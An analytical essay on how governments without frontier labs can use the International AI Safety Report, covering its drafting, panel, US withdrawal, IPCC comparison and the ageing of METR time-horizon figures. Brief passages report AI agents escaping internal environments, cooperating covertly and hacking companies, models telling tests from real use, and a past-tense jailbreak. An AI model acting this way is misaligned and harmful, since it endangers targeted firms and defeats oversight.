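# The International AI Safety Report as an evidence base for governments without frontier labs

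## What the Report is and why governments without frontier labs need it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The British government commissioned it at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two full editions have followed, the 2025 Report and the 2026 Report, both written for policymakers.

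The newer edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. Narrow AI does one thing, such as playing chess. A model is the trained program, and a system is what a company builds around it. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, and a frontier lab is a company that develops it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most governments have no frontier lab on their territory and no access to frontier models before release, so the Report is one of the few full accounts of frontier progress available to them.

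### What a frontier lab knows

A frontier lab can use a new model inside the company before anyone else has access to it, which is called internal deployment. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Developers also know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on their own evaluations, which test what it can do and how it behaves. Outsiders see only some of this information, often in a system card that the developer publishes with the model. Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding the rest, including intellectual property and security, but withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed training data.

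A government cannot solve this problem by repeating the labs' work. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020. If that continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Developers are also disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the code used to train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest models.

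Incidents inside a lab can also take time to come out. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) from OpenAI and Anthropic that had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In mid-August, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) was still adding details about what the agents had done beforehand, and members of the US Congress were demanding action to establish what had happened. Unlike those legislators, a ministry in Nairobi or Santiago does not have OpenAI in its own jurisdiction.

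A lab's plans also matter, above all who will get a model and when. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, 2026. The US government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their cyber capabilities. It therefore had a say before release. The European Union, despite its large market, had no access to Anthropic's most advanced cyber model. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the MEP Sandro Gozi argued that Europe cannot rely on private companies to understand its own vulnerabilities. Smaller states presumably have even less leverage. According to The New York Times,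 countries without powerful models and computing infrastructure risk depending on a few companies, with little influence over how those companies design and safeguard their products.

The labs' own knowledge is incomplete. Developers cannot always predict how a trained model will behave, and pre-release tests are a poor guide to its behaviour in the real world. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers too may miss a dangerous capability.

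### Where the labs are

Few countries produce "notable" AI models. A chart in the 2026 Report attributes 64.5% of those developed in 2024 to the United States, 24.2% to China and 12.3% to the rest of the world, which adds up to 101%. The underlying counts come from the research organisation Epoch AI via the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which lists 40 models for the United States, 15 for China, three for France and one each for Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. The seven models from outside the United States and China make up 11.3% of the 62, so the printed 12.3% is probably a slip. The error doesn't affect the overall picture, but an official who copies the chart into a briefing should correct it.

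| Origin | Models, 2024 | Share printed in the 2026 Report | Share worked out from the counts | Models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 50 |
| China | 15 | 24.2% | 24.2% | 30 |
| Everywhere else listed | 7 | 12.3% | 11.3% | 9 |

The 2025 column comes from the newer Stanford survey, in which South Korea has five models and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. The web summary of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Its counts may differ from the column's because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database, but the ranking is the same.

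"Notable" is a much broader category than "frontier". Epoch AI includes a model if it meets any of five conditions: a record benchmark score, more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, more than a million monthly users, or a training cost above $1 million. Leading systems cost many times more than that, so a country with one model on the list may have nothing near the frontier. The count also goes by the authors' institutions, which may not be in the same country as the lab's head office. Britain does not appear in the 2024 list, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

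Even on this generous measure, 22 of the 29 countries that attended the Bletchley summit had no notable model in 2024. They can't count on universities to fill the gap either, because industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia alone produced one. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, accounted for 42.

### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 Report

The imbalance was already a theme at Bletchley. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told the summit that until then only the companies developing new AI models had tested their safety, and that this must change (Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). A group of "like-minded" governments agreed with AI companies to test new models together before release. Britain and the United States were setting up public institutes to do this testing, and the companies agreed to deepen Britain's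 privileged access to their models. The other countries at the summit did not get that kind of access, but all the countries there were promised a shared scientific report. Sunak compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for the world's governments.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), dated November 2, sets out the mandate. The countries at the summit agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI. Britain would commission Bengio as chair and supply a secretariat, and an Expert Advisory Panel of country representatives would advise. The report would summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material" and point out where more research was needed. It would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

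The statement does not give the writers a right to inspect models, run tests or demand documents from companies. They can use what others have published and what companies volunteer.

An interim report came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul, with 75 contributing experts (Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, with 96 experts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio (2025)) gives that count and lists the panel members by country. The 2026 Report was published on February 3, 2026 (PR Newswire (2026), *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*), shortly before a summit in India, with more than 100 contributing experts. The United States nominated a panel member for the 2025 Report but is missing from the 2026 list. The 2026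 Report also has a narrower scope. Short supplements called Key Updates come out between full editions.

### Three questions and a dilemma

The 2026 Report has a chapter on each of three questions: what general-purpose AI can do now and how that might change, what risks it poses, and what ways of managing those risks exist and how well they work. These questions have hardly changed since 2025.

Bengio and colleagues also kept to the rule against recommendations, so governments have to find their own remedies for the policy weaknesses the Report describes. Some current rules, for example, apply to a model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which may undermine such thresholds. They do not say whether governments should lower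 the thresholds, replace them or leave them alone.

The Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" to explain why governments find this kind of decision so hard. The capabilities of the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes longer to gather and major legislation takes years. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may lock in measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for firm evidence may leave its society unprotected.

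Biological weapons are a good example of decisions made under this kind of uncertainty. In 2025, several private companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, though they had no proof that they would. Based on their own tests, the companies released the models with additional safeguards. A government elsewhere then had to judge whether those safeguards were enough, with less information than the companies had.

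Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes, gaps in scientific understanding and unequal access to information. The difference matters to a government without a frontier lab. If nobody yet understands how a model will behave, more research may eventually help, and a ministry that could not have gathered the results alone can get them from a good synthesis. But if a company already has the answer and keeps it private, waiting won't help unless somebody makes the company disclose it, which a review of published work cannot do.

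### An independent picture, or developers' evidence late?

An official deciding how far to rely on the Report needs to know whether it gives an independent account of frontier AI or mainly repeats, some months later, what developers have chosen to publish.

There is a serious case that the Report is independent. The experts who write it have full discretion over its content, and most of them work at universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta comment on drafts, as do some thirty civil society organisations, but the writers decide which comments to accept. The Report includes findings that don't flatter the industry. Bengio and colleagues write that performance on tests often seems to overstate a system's practical usefulness, and they cite research in which people got past a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request into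 the past tense. A ministry that read only system cards would have each company's account of its own product. The Report lets it compare those accounts with academic work and see where the experts disagree, using evidence that few small governments could assemble themselves.

Reliance on industry sources and the delay before publication limit the Report's value as evidence. The 2026 Report cites industry sources, which it marks with an asterisk, for eleven of the twelve language systems it lists as examples. For many basic facts about a frontier model, there may be no other source. Writing for the 2025 Report ended on December 5, 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had beaten all earlier models on several of the field's hardest tests. Bengio added a note at the front reminding readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. The 2026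 Report draws on evidence published before December 2025, which predates GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A government can cite the Report as evidence in its own right if it is an independent assessment. If it mostly relays what developers have published, officials would do better to treat it as a well-organised guide to company documents, and to check who produced each important claim, and when, before basing policy on it.

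## Who writes the Report and who can change its text

The Report's independence depends first on who controls its text, and formally that is the Chair. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, gives the Chair the final decision on the Report's scope, who writes it and its content, "including wording in the final version".

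The document dates from February 2024, covers only the first Report, and was due for review before any later one. But in July 2025 an official notice about Bengio's panel still referred readers to it for the second edition, and the 2026 Report describes much the same process.

### From planning to publication

The planning phase of the 2026 Report ran from February to July 2025. Bengio's two advisers for this phase were Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, respectively the lead writer and scientific lead of the 2025 Report. After a consultation, the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 Report had covered. A government that cares about those subjects had its best chance to object at this stage, because reviewers of a finished draft can correct individual sentences but are unlikely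 to get a new chapter added.

Thirty-three people wrote the text: two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 others. One of the 24, Tiancheng Hu, is a PhD student who co-wrote the section on current capabilities, according to the University of Cambridge. The Chair picks the writers with advice from the secretariat, which also handles recruitment and the Report's administrative work.

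Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then combine the chapters into one draft and send it to the Expert Advisory Panel, companies, civil society organisations and 24 senior advisers, who include the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The writers and the Chair accept the comments they find appropriate. Under the 2024 procedures, panel members also see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can ask for their view to be noted in a footnote or an appendix.

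The Report names its reviewers but does not publish their comments, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI or the French government asked the writers to change. Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the draft, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ one of the writers, so their comments are not fully external. The Report lists about 70 more people as "informal reviewers" without giving their employers, including James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

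### What a seat on the panel is worth

The 2026 Report's nominees come from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to the abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Report also refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which can be misread as over 30 countries.

| Region | Countries with a nominee, 2026 | Number |
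|---|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 9 |
| East and South-East Asia | China, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | 6 |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 4 |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 |
| Latin America | Brazil, Chile, Mexico | 3 |
| Canada and Oceania | Australia, Canada, New Zealand | 3 |
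| South Asia | India | 1 |

The panel still consists of nominees from the countries Britain invited to Bletchley Park in 2023. The procedures call for a review of membership after each summit, but no country has joined since the interim report of May 2024. Some small states have nominees, including Ireland, New Zealand, Rwanda and Singapore, but no country in North Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands does. The 21 EU members without their own nominee, such as Poland and Sweden, have to rely on the EU's nominee, an official at the European AI Office.

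Most nominees to Bengio's panel are officials. Of the 31 people on the July 2025 list, 18 worked for ministries, public agencies or international organisations. New Zealand nominated a ministry's chief science adviser, the United Arab Emirates an associate project manager from its AI office, and Türkiye its industry ministry's head of EU and foreign relations. Brazil, Chile, China and India picked academics, and Japan picked the chief technology officer of Sony. South Korea's nominee is a professor at Seoul National University but is listed with the Nigerian nominee's job title, evidently a copying error. Australia and the Philippines had no nominee that month, as the planning phase was ending.

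The panel, chaired by Bengio, should meet at least twice for each edition. According to the 2026 Report, the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy. Members have no vote or veto, and if they cannot agree after a meeting, the Chair decides. Their job also includes sharing and promoting the findings at home, which is a little at odds with criticising them.

Ireland's first nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of the country's science funding agency, took his objections as far as the procedures allow. An appendix to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) records that he found the general tone "excessively negative". He argued that readers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then pay less attention. He also wanted later editions to cover education, democratic processes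 and the role of human rights assessments before deployment, and he called the absence of those assessments a significant omission. No other panel member had an objection printed. Neither full edition has an appendix of this kind, which could mean that the members agreed or that they settled their differences in private.

A nominee with a good argument may well change a draft, but there is no public record of how often this happens. A nominee can, however, count on a named objection at the back of the document, where other governments can read it. This is useful, particularly for a country with little other influence over AI policy.

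A government without a seat on the panel can still reach the writers through national organisations. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, names four Australian reviewers, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors, alongside the country's nominee. The 2026 reviewers also include the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia. A ministry in a country outside the panel could ask a local university or institute to offer the secretariat its help, preferably before the next edition's scope is fixed.

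### The British government's part

Governments have influence over the Report's content by design, but they don't control it. Government nominees, most of them officials, comment on drafts. These procedures don't support the claim in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for the 2025 edition, that there was "no industry or government influence over the content."

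Britain has more influence than the other governments. Nine of the 2026 Report's 14 secretariat members come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. British civil servants therefore help handle the other governments' comments and coordinate the edits, and they advise the Chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Britain's own nominee, Chris Johnson, is chief scientific adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Report appears in that department's research series. Britain pays for its share of this support, but its web page does not give the amount.

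There is no public sign that Britain has used this position to alter a finding. In his foreword to the 2025 Report, Bengio wrote that the British government's agreement to give the scientists complete independence was important to him. Relying on Britain may be a bigger risk to the Report's future than to its content. Britain agreed with the other participating countries to provide the secretariat only until they found a suitable long-term international home for it, and a year later the 2026 Report still had the same hosts. It is not obvious who would take over if the British government cut the budget.

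The Crown also owns the copyright, but the Open Government Licence lets anyone copy, translate or adapt the text as long as they acknowledge the source, so a ministry can produce its own national-language version without asking permission. Crown ownership still causes confusion about whose document this is. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report", although its disclaimer states that it does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. An official who cites the Report should describe it as a synthesis by independent experts, not as British policy or as something the nominating governments have agreed.

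### The companies' part

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. But he invited them to submit evidence for the first full edition, on the grounds that they drive most advances in AI and also research its risks. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 Report and 18 reviewed the 2026 Report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both, and OpenAI reviewed only the second. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed only the 2025 Report, and no Chinese company reviewed the 2026 Report. The reviewers also included much smaller firms, such as Qhala from Kenya and Digital Umuganda from Rwanda.

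Companies comment on the same consolidated draft as the panel and have no more power than the panel over the final wording. Their comments are useful because a developer can spot factual errors about its own model that no academic would notice. But a developer may also ask the writers to play down a risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, describes strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for frontier developers to present their systems' risks "conservatively". Readers would need to see the companies' comments to check whether this happened.

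None of the 33 writers works for a frontier lab. The labs probably influence the Report more through the research they publish than through any comments on its drafts.

### The writers and their Chair

Eleven of the 33 writers work at institutions in the United States and eleven in Britain. France, Germany and Canada have two each, and China and the Netherlands one each. Two writers are independent, and one works at Telic Research, a small organisation. No writer's institution is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, India or South-East Asia. Where people work reveals little about where they come from or what they know, but it does affect which evidence they have close at hand. People working mainly in Britain and the United States have already decided what to put in a consolidated draft before a Kenyan or Indonesian nominee comments on it.

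The senior advisers are slightly more spread out geographically. They include Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, Alvaro Soto of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The interim report had a senior adviser from Data Science Nigeria, but the 2026 Report has none from an African institution.

The writers' outlook may matter as much as their location. At least eight of the 33 work for organisations that focus on the risks or governance of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. These organisations have much of the expertise, but people who join them are also more likely than average to think the risks are serious.

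Bengio campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he called uncontrolled frontier AI an "unprecedented threat" and said that the companies building it had no convincing technical solutions. He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and the UN's *Panel Members* page lists him as co-chair of its scientific panel on AI. Other leading researchers reject his view of the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence as "complete B.S." An official inclined to agree with LeCun may wonder whether a campaigner can fairly chair a review that is supposed to make no recommendations.

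The contributors include sceptics, which is often cited in reply to the concern that Bengio picked only people who agree with him. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is a senior adviser, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. The two are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, and they criticise predictions of imminent superintelligence. Their participation weakens the concern, but it doesn't prove that they approve of the result, because contributors do not sign off on the whole text and Bengio makes the final decisions about it.

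The Report's content is better evidence of how far Bengio's own views shape it. Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue or accelerate, and they present the likelihood of the gravest scenarios as uncertain. A campaigner writing alone would probably not have put it that way. Bengio's views are more likely to affect which subjects the Report covers. The 2026 Report concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) observes that AI experts disagree most about some of the most extreme of these. The Report can be accurate about each of these risks and still lead an official to think they matter more than bias or privacy, which it leaves to others.

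Another objection concerns method. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the 2025 Report, praises the Report's conclusions as comprehensive and informative but criticizes it for dealing mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. It argues that safety is a property of the whole system in which people use AI, and that a reliable model is not necessarily a safe one. Roel Dobbe, who wrote the response, is among the informal reviewers of the 2026 Report, which suggests that the team listens to its critics.

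### The United States declines to back the 2026 Report

The United States had a nominee on the panel from the start. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce held the seat for the 2025 Report, and by July 2025 Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, had replaced him. The panel still had 30 countries in October, according to the First Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), and in November, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The number was down to 29 when the 2026 Report came out in February. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final one.

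The Department of Commerce did not explain the decision. It may have objected to something in the text, or the refusal may have been part of a wider retreat from international commitments, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The Trump administration had already made its attitude to AI safety diplomacy clear at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025).

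The US government's refusal to put its name to the Report probably made little difference to the text, and it does not weaken the evidence on any given risk. Bengio can publish the Report without any nominee signing it, and American officials had already been able to comment. A third of the writers work in the United States, and the big American developers reviewed the draft.

For other governments, the loss is mainly diplomatic. In talks with American officials or companies, they can no longer present the Report as facts that the US government helped to establish. China still has a nominee, so the Report remains common ground between China and the other countries on the panel, though a nomination implies only modest support.

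Later editions could suffer more if the United States stops commenting altogether. American officials who have seen the results of their government's pre-release assessments can tell the writers when a draft is wrong or out of date, even if they cannot say why. Without them, Britain's testers would be among the few people left in government who could do that.

### How the IPCC does it

The Report's rule on who approves its text is nearly the opposite of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's, although the UK government said when it announced the principles in February 2024 that they drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC.

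Under the IPCC's (2018) procedures, experts review a first draft, and then governments and experts review a second. Governments also have to approve the summary for policymakers, the part ministers are most likely to read. They do this by consensus, as Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) explain in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. Governments only "accept" the longer chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing them line by line, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet. Scientists may still have to edit a chapter afterwards to match the summary.

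Governments have approved summaries of climate science sentence by sentence, which gives those summaries a standing that the Report doesn't have. A government that has spent a week arguing over a summary and then approved it cannot easily dismiss it at the next round of negotiations. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argue that a shared, science-based picture of reality is an important first step when countries with different interests need to act together. The Report offers governments a picture that experts have drawn up with advice from governments.

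Line-by-line approval by governments takes time and sometimes makes a report less candid. In March 2023, delegates from 195 nations went through the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report this way. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which draws on the only news outlet allowed in the room, reported that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other big emitters or fossil fuel producers weakened its message. *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023) reports that the governments finished the 36-page summary more than 48 hours late. The whole assessment took from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 authors, according to SWP (2025), a German foreign policy institute. An AI report on that schedule would come too late to be useful to a ministry. Bengio produced the interim AI report within about six months of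 the Bletchley summit.

If the IPCC's rules had applied to the 2026 Report, American negotiators could have held up the summary until they got changes. Under the Report's own rules, the United States could only withdraw, and the text was published without it. This is an advantage for governments without frontier labs, because the countries that host the labs have the most to lose from an unflattering account of frontier AI. But no government has committed itself to the findings, and any of them can withdraw as the United States did.

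Intermediate designs are possible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for the UN's new panel, would let an advisory council amend the text if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change. The council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by the same majority, with dissenting opinions noted.

| | The Report | Oxford Martin proposal | IPCC summary |
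|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the wording | The Chair | The council can amend it by a two-thirds vote | Governments, by consensus |
| What one government can do alone | Comment and have its dissent noted | Propose an amendment and have its dissent noted | Hold up approval |
| What publication says about governments' views | Nothing definite | At least two-thirds of the council approve | All the governments taking part approve |

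*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the difficulty as a matter of politics at least as much as technical design, because an assessment body needs insulation from commercial and geopolitical pressure but also the legitimacy that comes from broad participation. A two-thirds rule would redistribute power without removing that tension. On a panel of 32 members, an amendment would need 22 votes. Neither the United States nor China could block the text alone, and Ireland could have forced a change of tone in 2024 only by persuading 21 others. But 22 nominees acting together could also overrule the scientists on a point of evidence, which no group of governments can do now.

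## Dating a claim and correcting for its age

Before relying on a claim in the Report, an official needs to know how old the claim is. Three delays add to its age. Researchers take time to publish their measurements. The Report's writers stop considering new work at a set date, the evidence cut-off, and then need time to finish and release the text. Months may pass after that before anyone in a ministry reads it.

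The 2026 Report, released on February 3, 2026, uses evidence published before December 2025. If an official reads it in December 2026, even its newest evidence is a year old, and much of the rest is older. For example, the estimate that developers need two to six times less computing power each year to reach the same performance comes from a 2024 study.

The delay between measuring and publishing is harder to see from outside. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, needs at least one or two weeks to run and check its main evaluation. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says publication can come much later. METR also skips some models. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so the best model in its results was not necessarily the best on the market.

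### The note on o3

The 2025 Report shows that a text can go out of date even in the weeks between writing and publication. Writing ended in December 2024, and before the Report was published, OpenAI announced results for o3, a model it had not yet released. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up, and said a likely reason was that developers were giving models more computing power for each problem. He also wrote that there was no public information about how o3 handled real-world work, and nothing yet to confirm or rule out major new risks.

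The note left the chapters unchanged. Bengio asked readers to keep the new results in mind when reading the risk assessments, but readers had to work out which assessments should change. The results came from OpenAI, and METR did not publish its own measurement of o3 until April 2025. An official who in December 2026 quotes the 2025 Report on AI's abilities is using two-year-old evidence that the Chair had qualified before publication.

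### How METR measures progress

The 2026 Report's main figures on how fast AI is improving at software work come from METR, and they show how a claim ages. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Its 170 tasks in research and software engineering range from bug fixes that take minutes to features that take days. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

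For each system, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The number a stands for the system's ability, and b for how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p equals a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%.

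GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, and agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. The success rates are averages across tasks, and results can vary widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

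Bengio and colleagues give the 80% horizon as 25 minutes in one place, 30 minutes in others and "20–30 minutes" in a technical supplement. They give the 50% horizon as "just over two hours" in one passage and 2.5 hours in another. The figures of 25 minutes and "just over two hours" match GPT-5's, so they probably date from August 2025, almost four months before the cut-off. METR had published a longer horizon by the cut-off, and by the day the Report came out the longest was more than twice GPT-5's original figure.

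| Date | What happened | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | METR publishes its result for GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 19, 2025 | METR adds GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Just under 3 hours |
| End of November 2025 | Evidence cut-off for the 2026 Report | |
| December 19, 2025 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| January 29, 2026 | METR re-estimates GPT-5 with more tasks | 3 hours 34 minutes |
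| February 3, 2026 | Publication of the 2026 Report | |
| February 20, 2026 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 20, 2026 | METR publishes an update that covers GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The January row is a warning in itself. GPT-5 had not changed, but its horizon rose by 55% because METR had changed the tasks.

### Working out the correction

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, an official can update an old figure by multiplying it by 2^(age ÷ doubling time). Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, a 30-minute horizon at 80% success would grow to 30 × 2^(12/7), or about 98 minutes, after a year. With a four-month doubling time, it would grow to 240 minutes.

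The starting date matters too. If the 80% figure is GPT-5's 25 minutes from August 2025, it was 16 months old in December 2026, not 12.

| Doubling time | 30 minutes, a year later | 25 minutes, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 98 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 4 months | 4 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 3.6 months | About 5 hours | About 9 hours |

The seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019. In January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170, METR (2026) found the same long-run trend but faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the change comes from the new tasks, which raised the estimates for recent models and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving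 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Press coverage has confused these numbers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the finding of METR's original chart, which showed seven. An official may find seven months in the Report and four in a newspaper. Both figures can be correct because they describe trends over different periods.

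The results for 2026 fit the faster rate better. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. By November 2026, the horizon would reach about ten hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 41 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR presumably used some of the same results to calculate the 3.6-month figure, so this is not an independent test of it. But it suggests that an official who updates the Report's figures using the Report's own doubling time will greatly underestimate the current horizon.

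A new measurement is better than an old one corrected for its age. Correction is for claims where nobody has repeated the measurement, and it is safer to give the corrected figure as a range than as a single number.

### How far to trust a time horizon

METR has few long tasks, and it often has to guess how long they take people. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but a working week is still near the limit of what anyone can measure this way.

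The unit is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data without assuming that a task gets harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects one of the 2026 Report's headline findings, that agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Most of that rise falls within the two-to-30-minute range, so it probably overstates how much the systems improved. The later rise from two hours to a working week falls outside the range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

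An official can put more weight on "doubling every few months" than on "25 minutes", because the trend is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

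The biggest problem for a ministry is judging from test tasks how well AI would do real work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. In real work, goals are often vague and colleagues have to agree on what counts as done. METR also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than what an experienced employee who knows the project could do.

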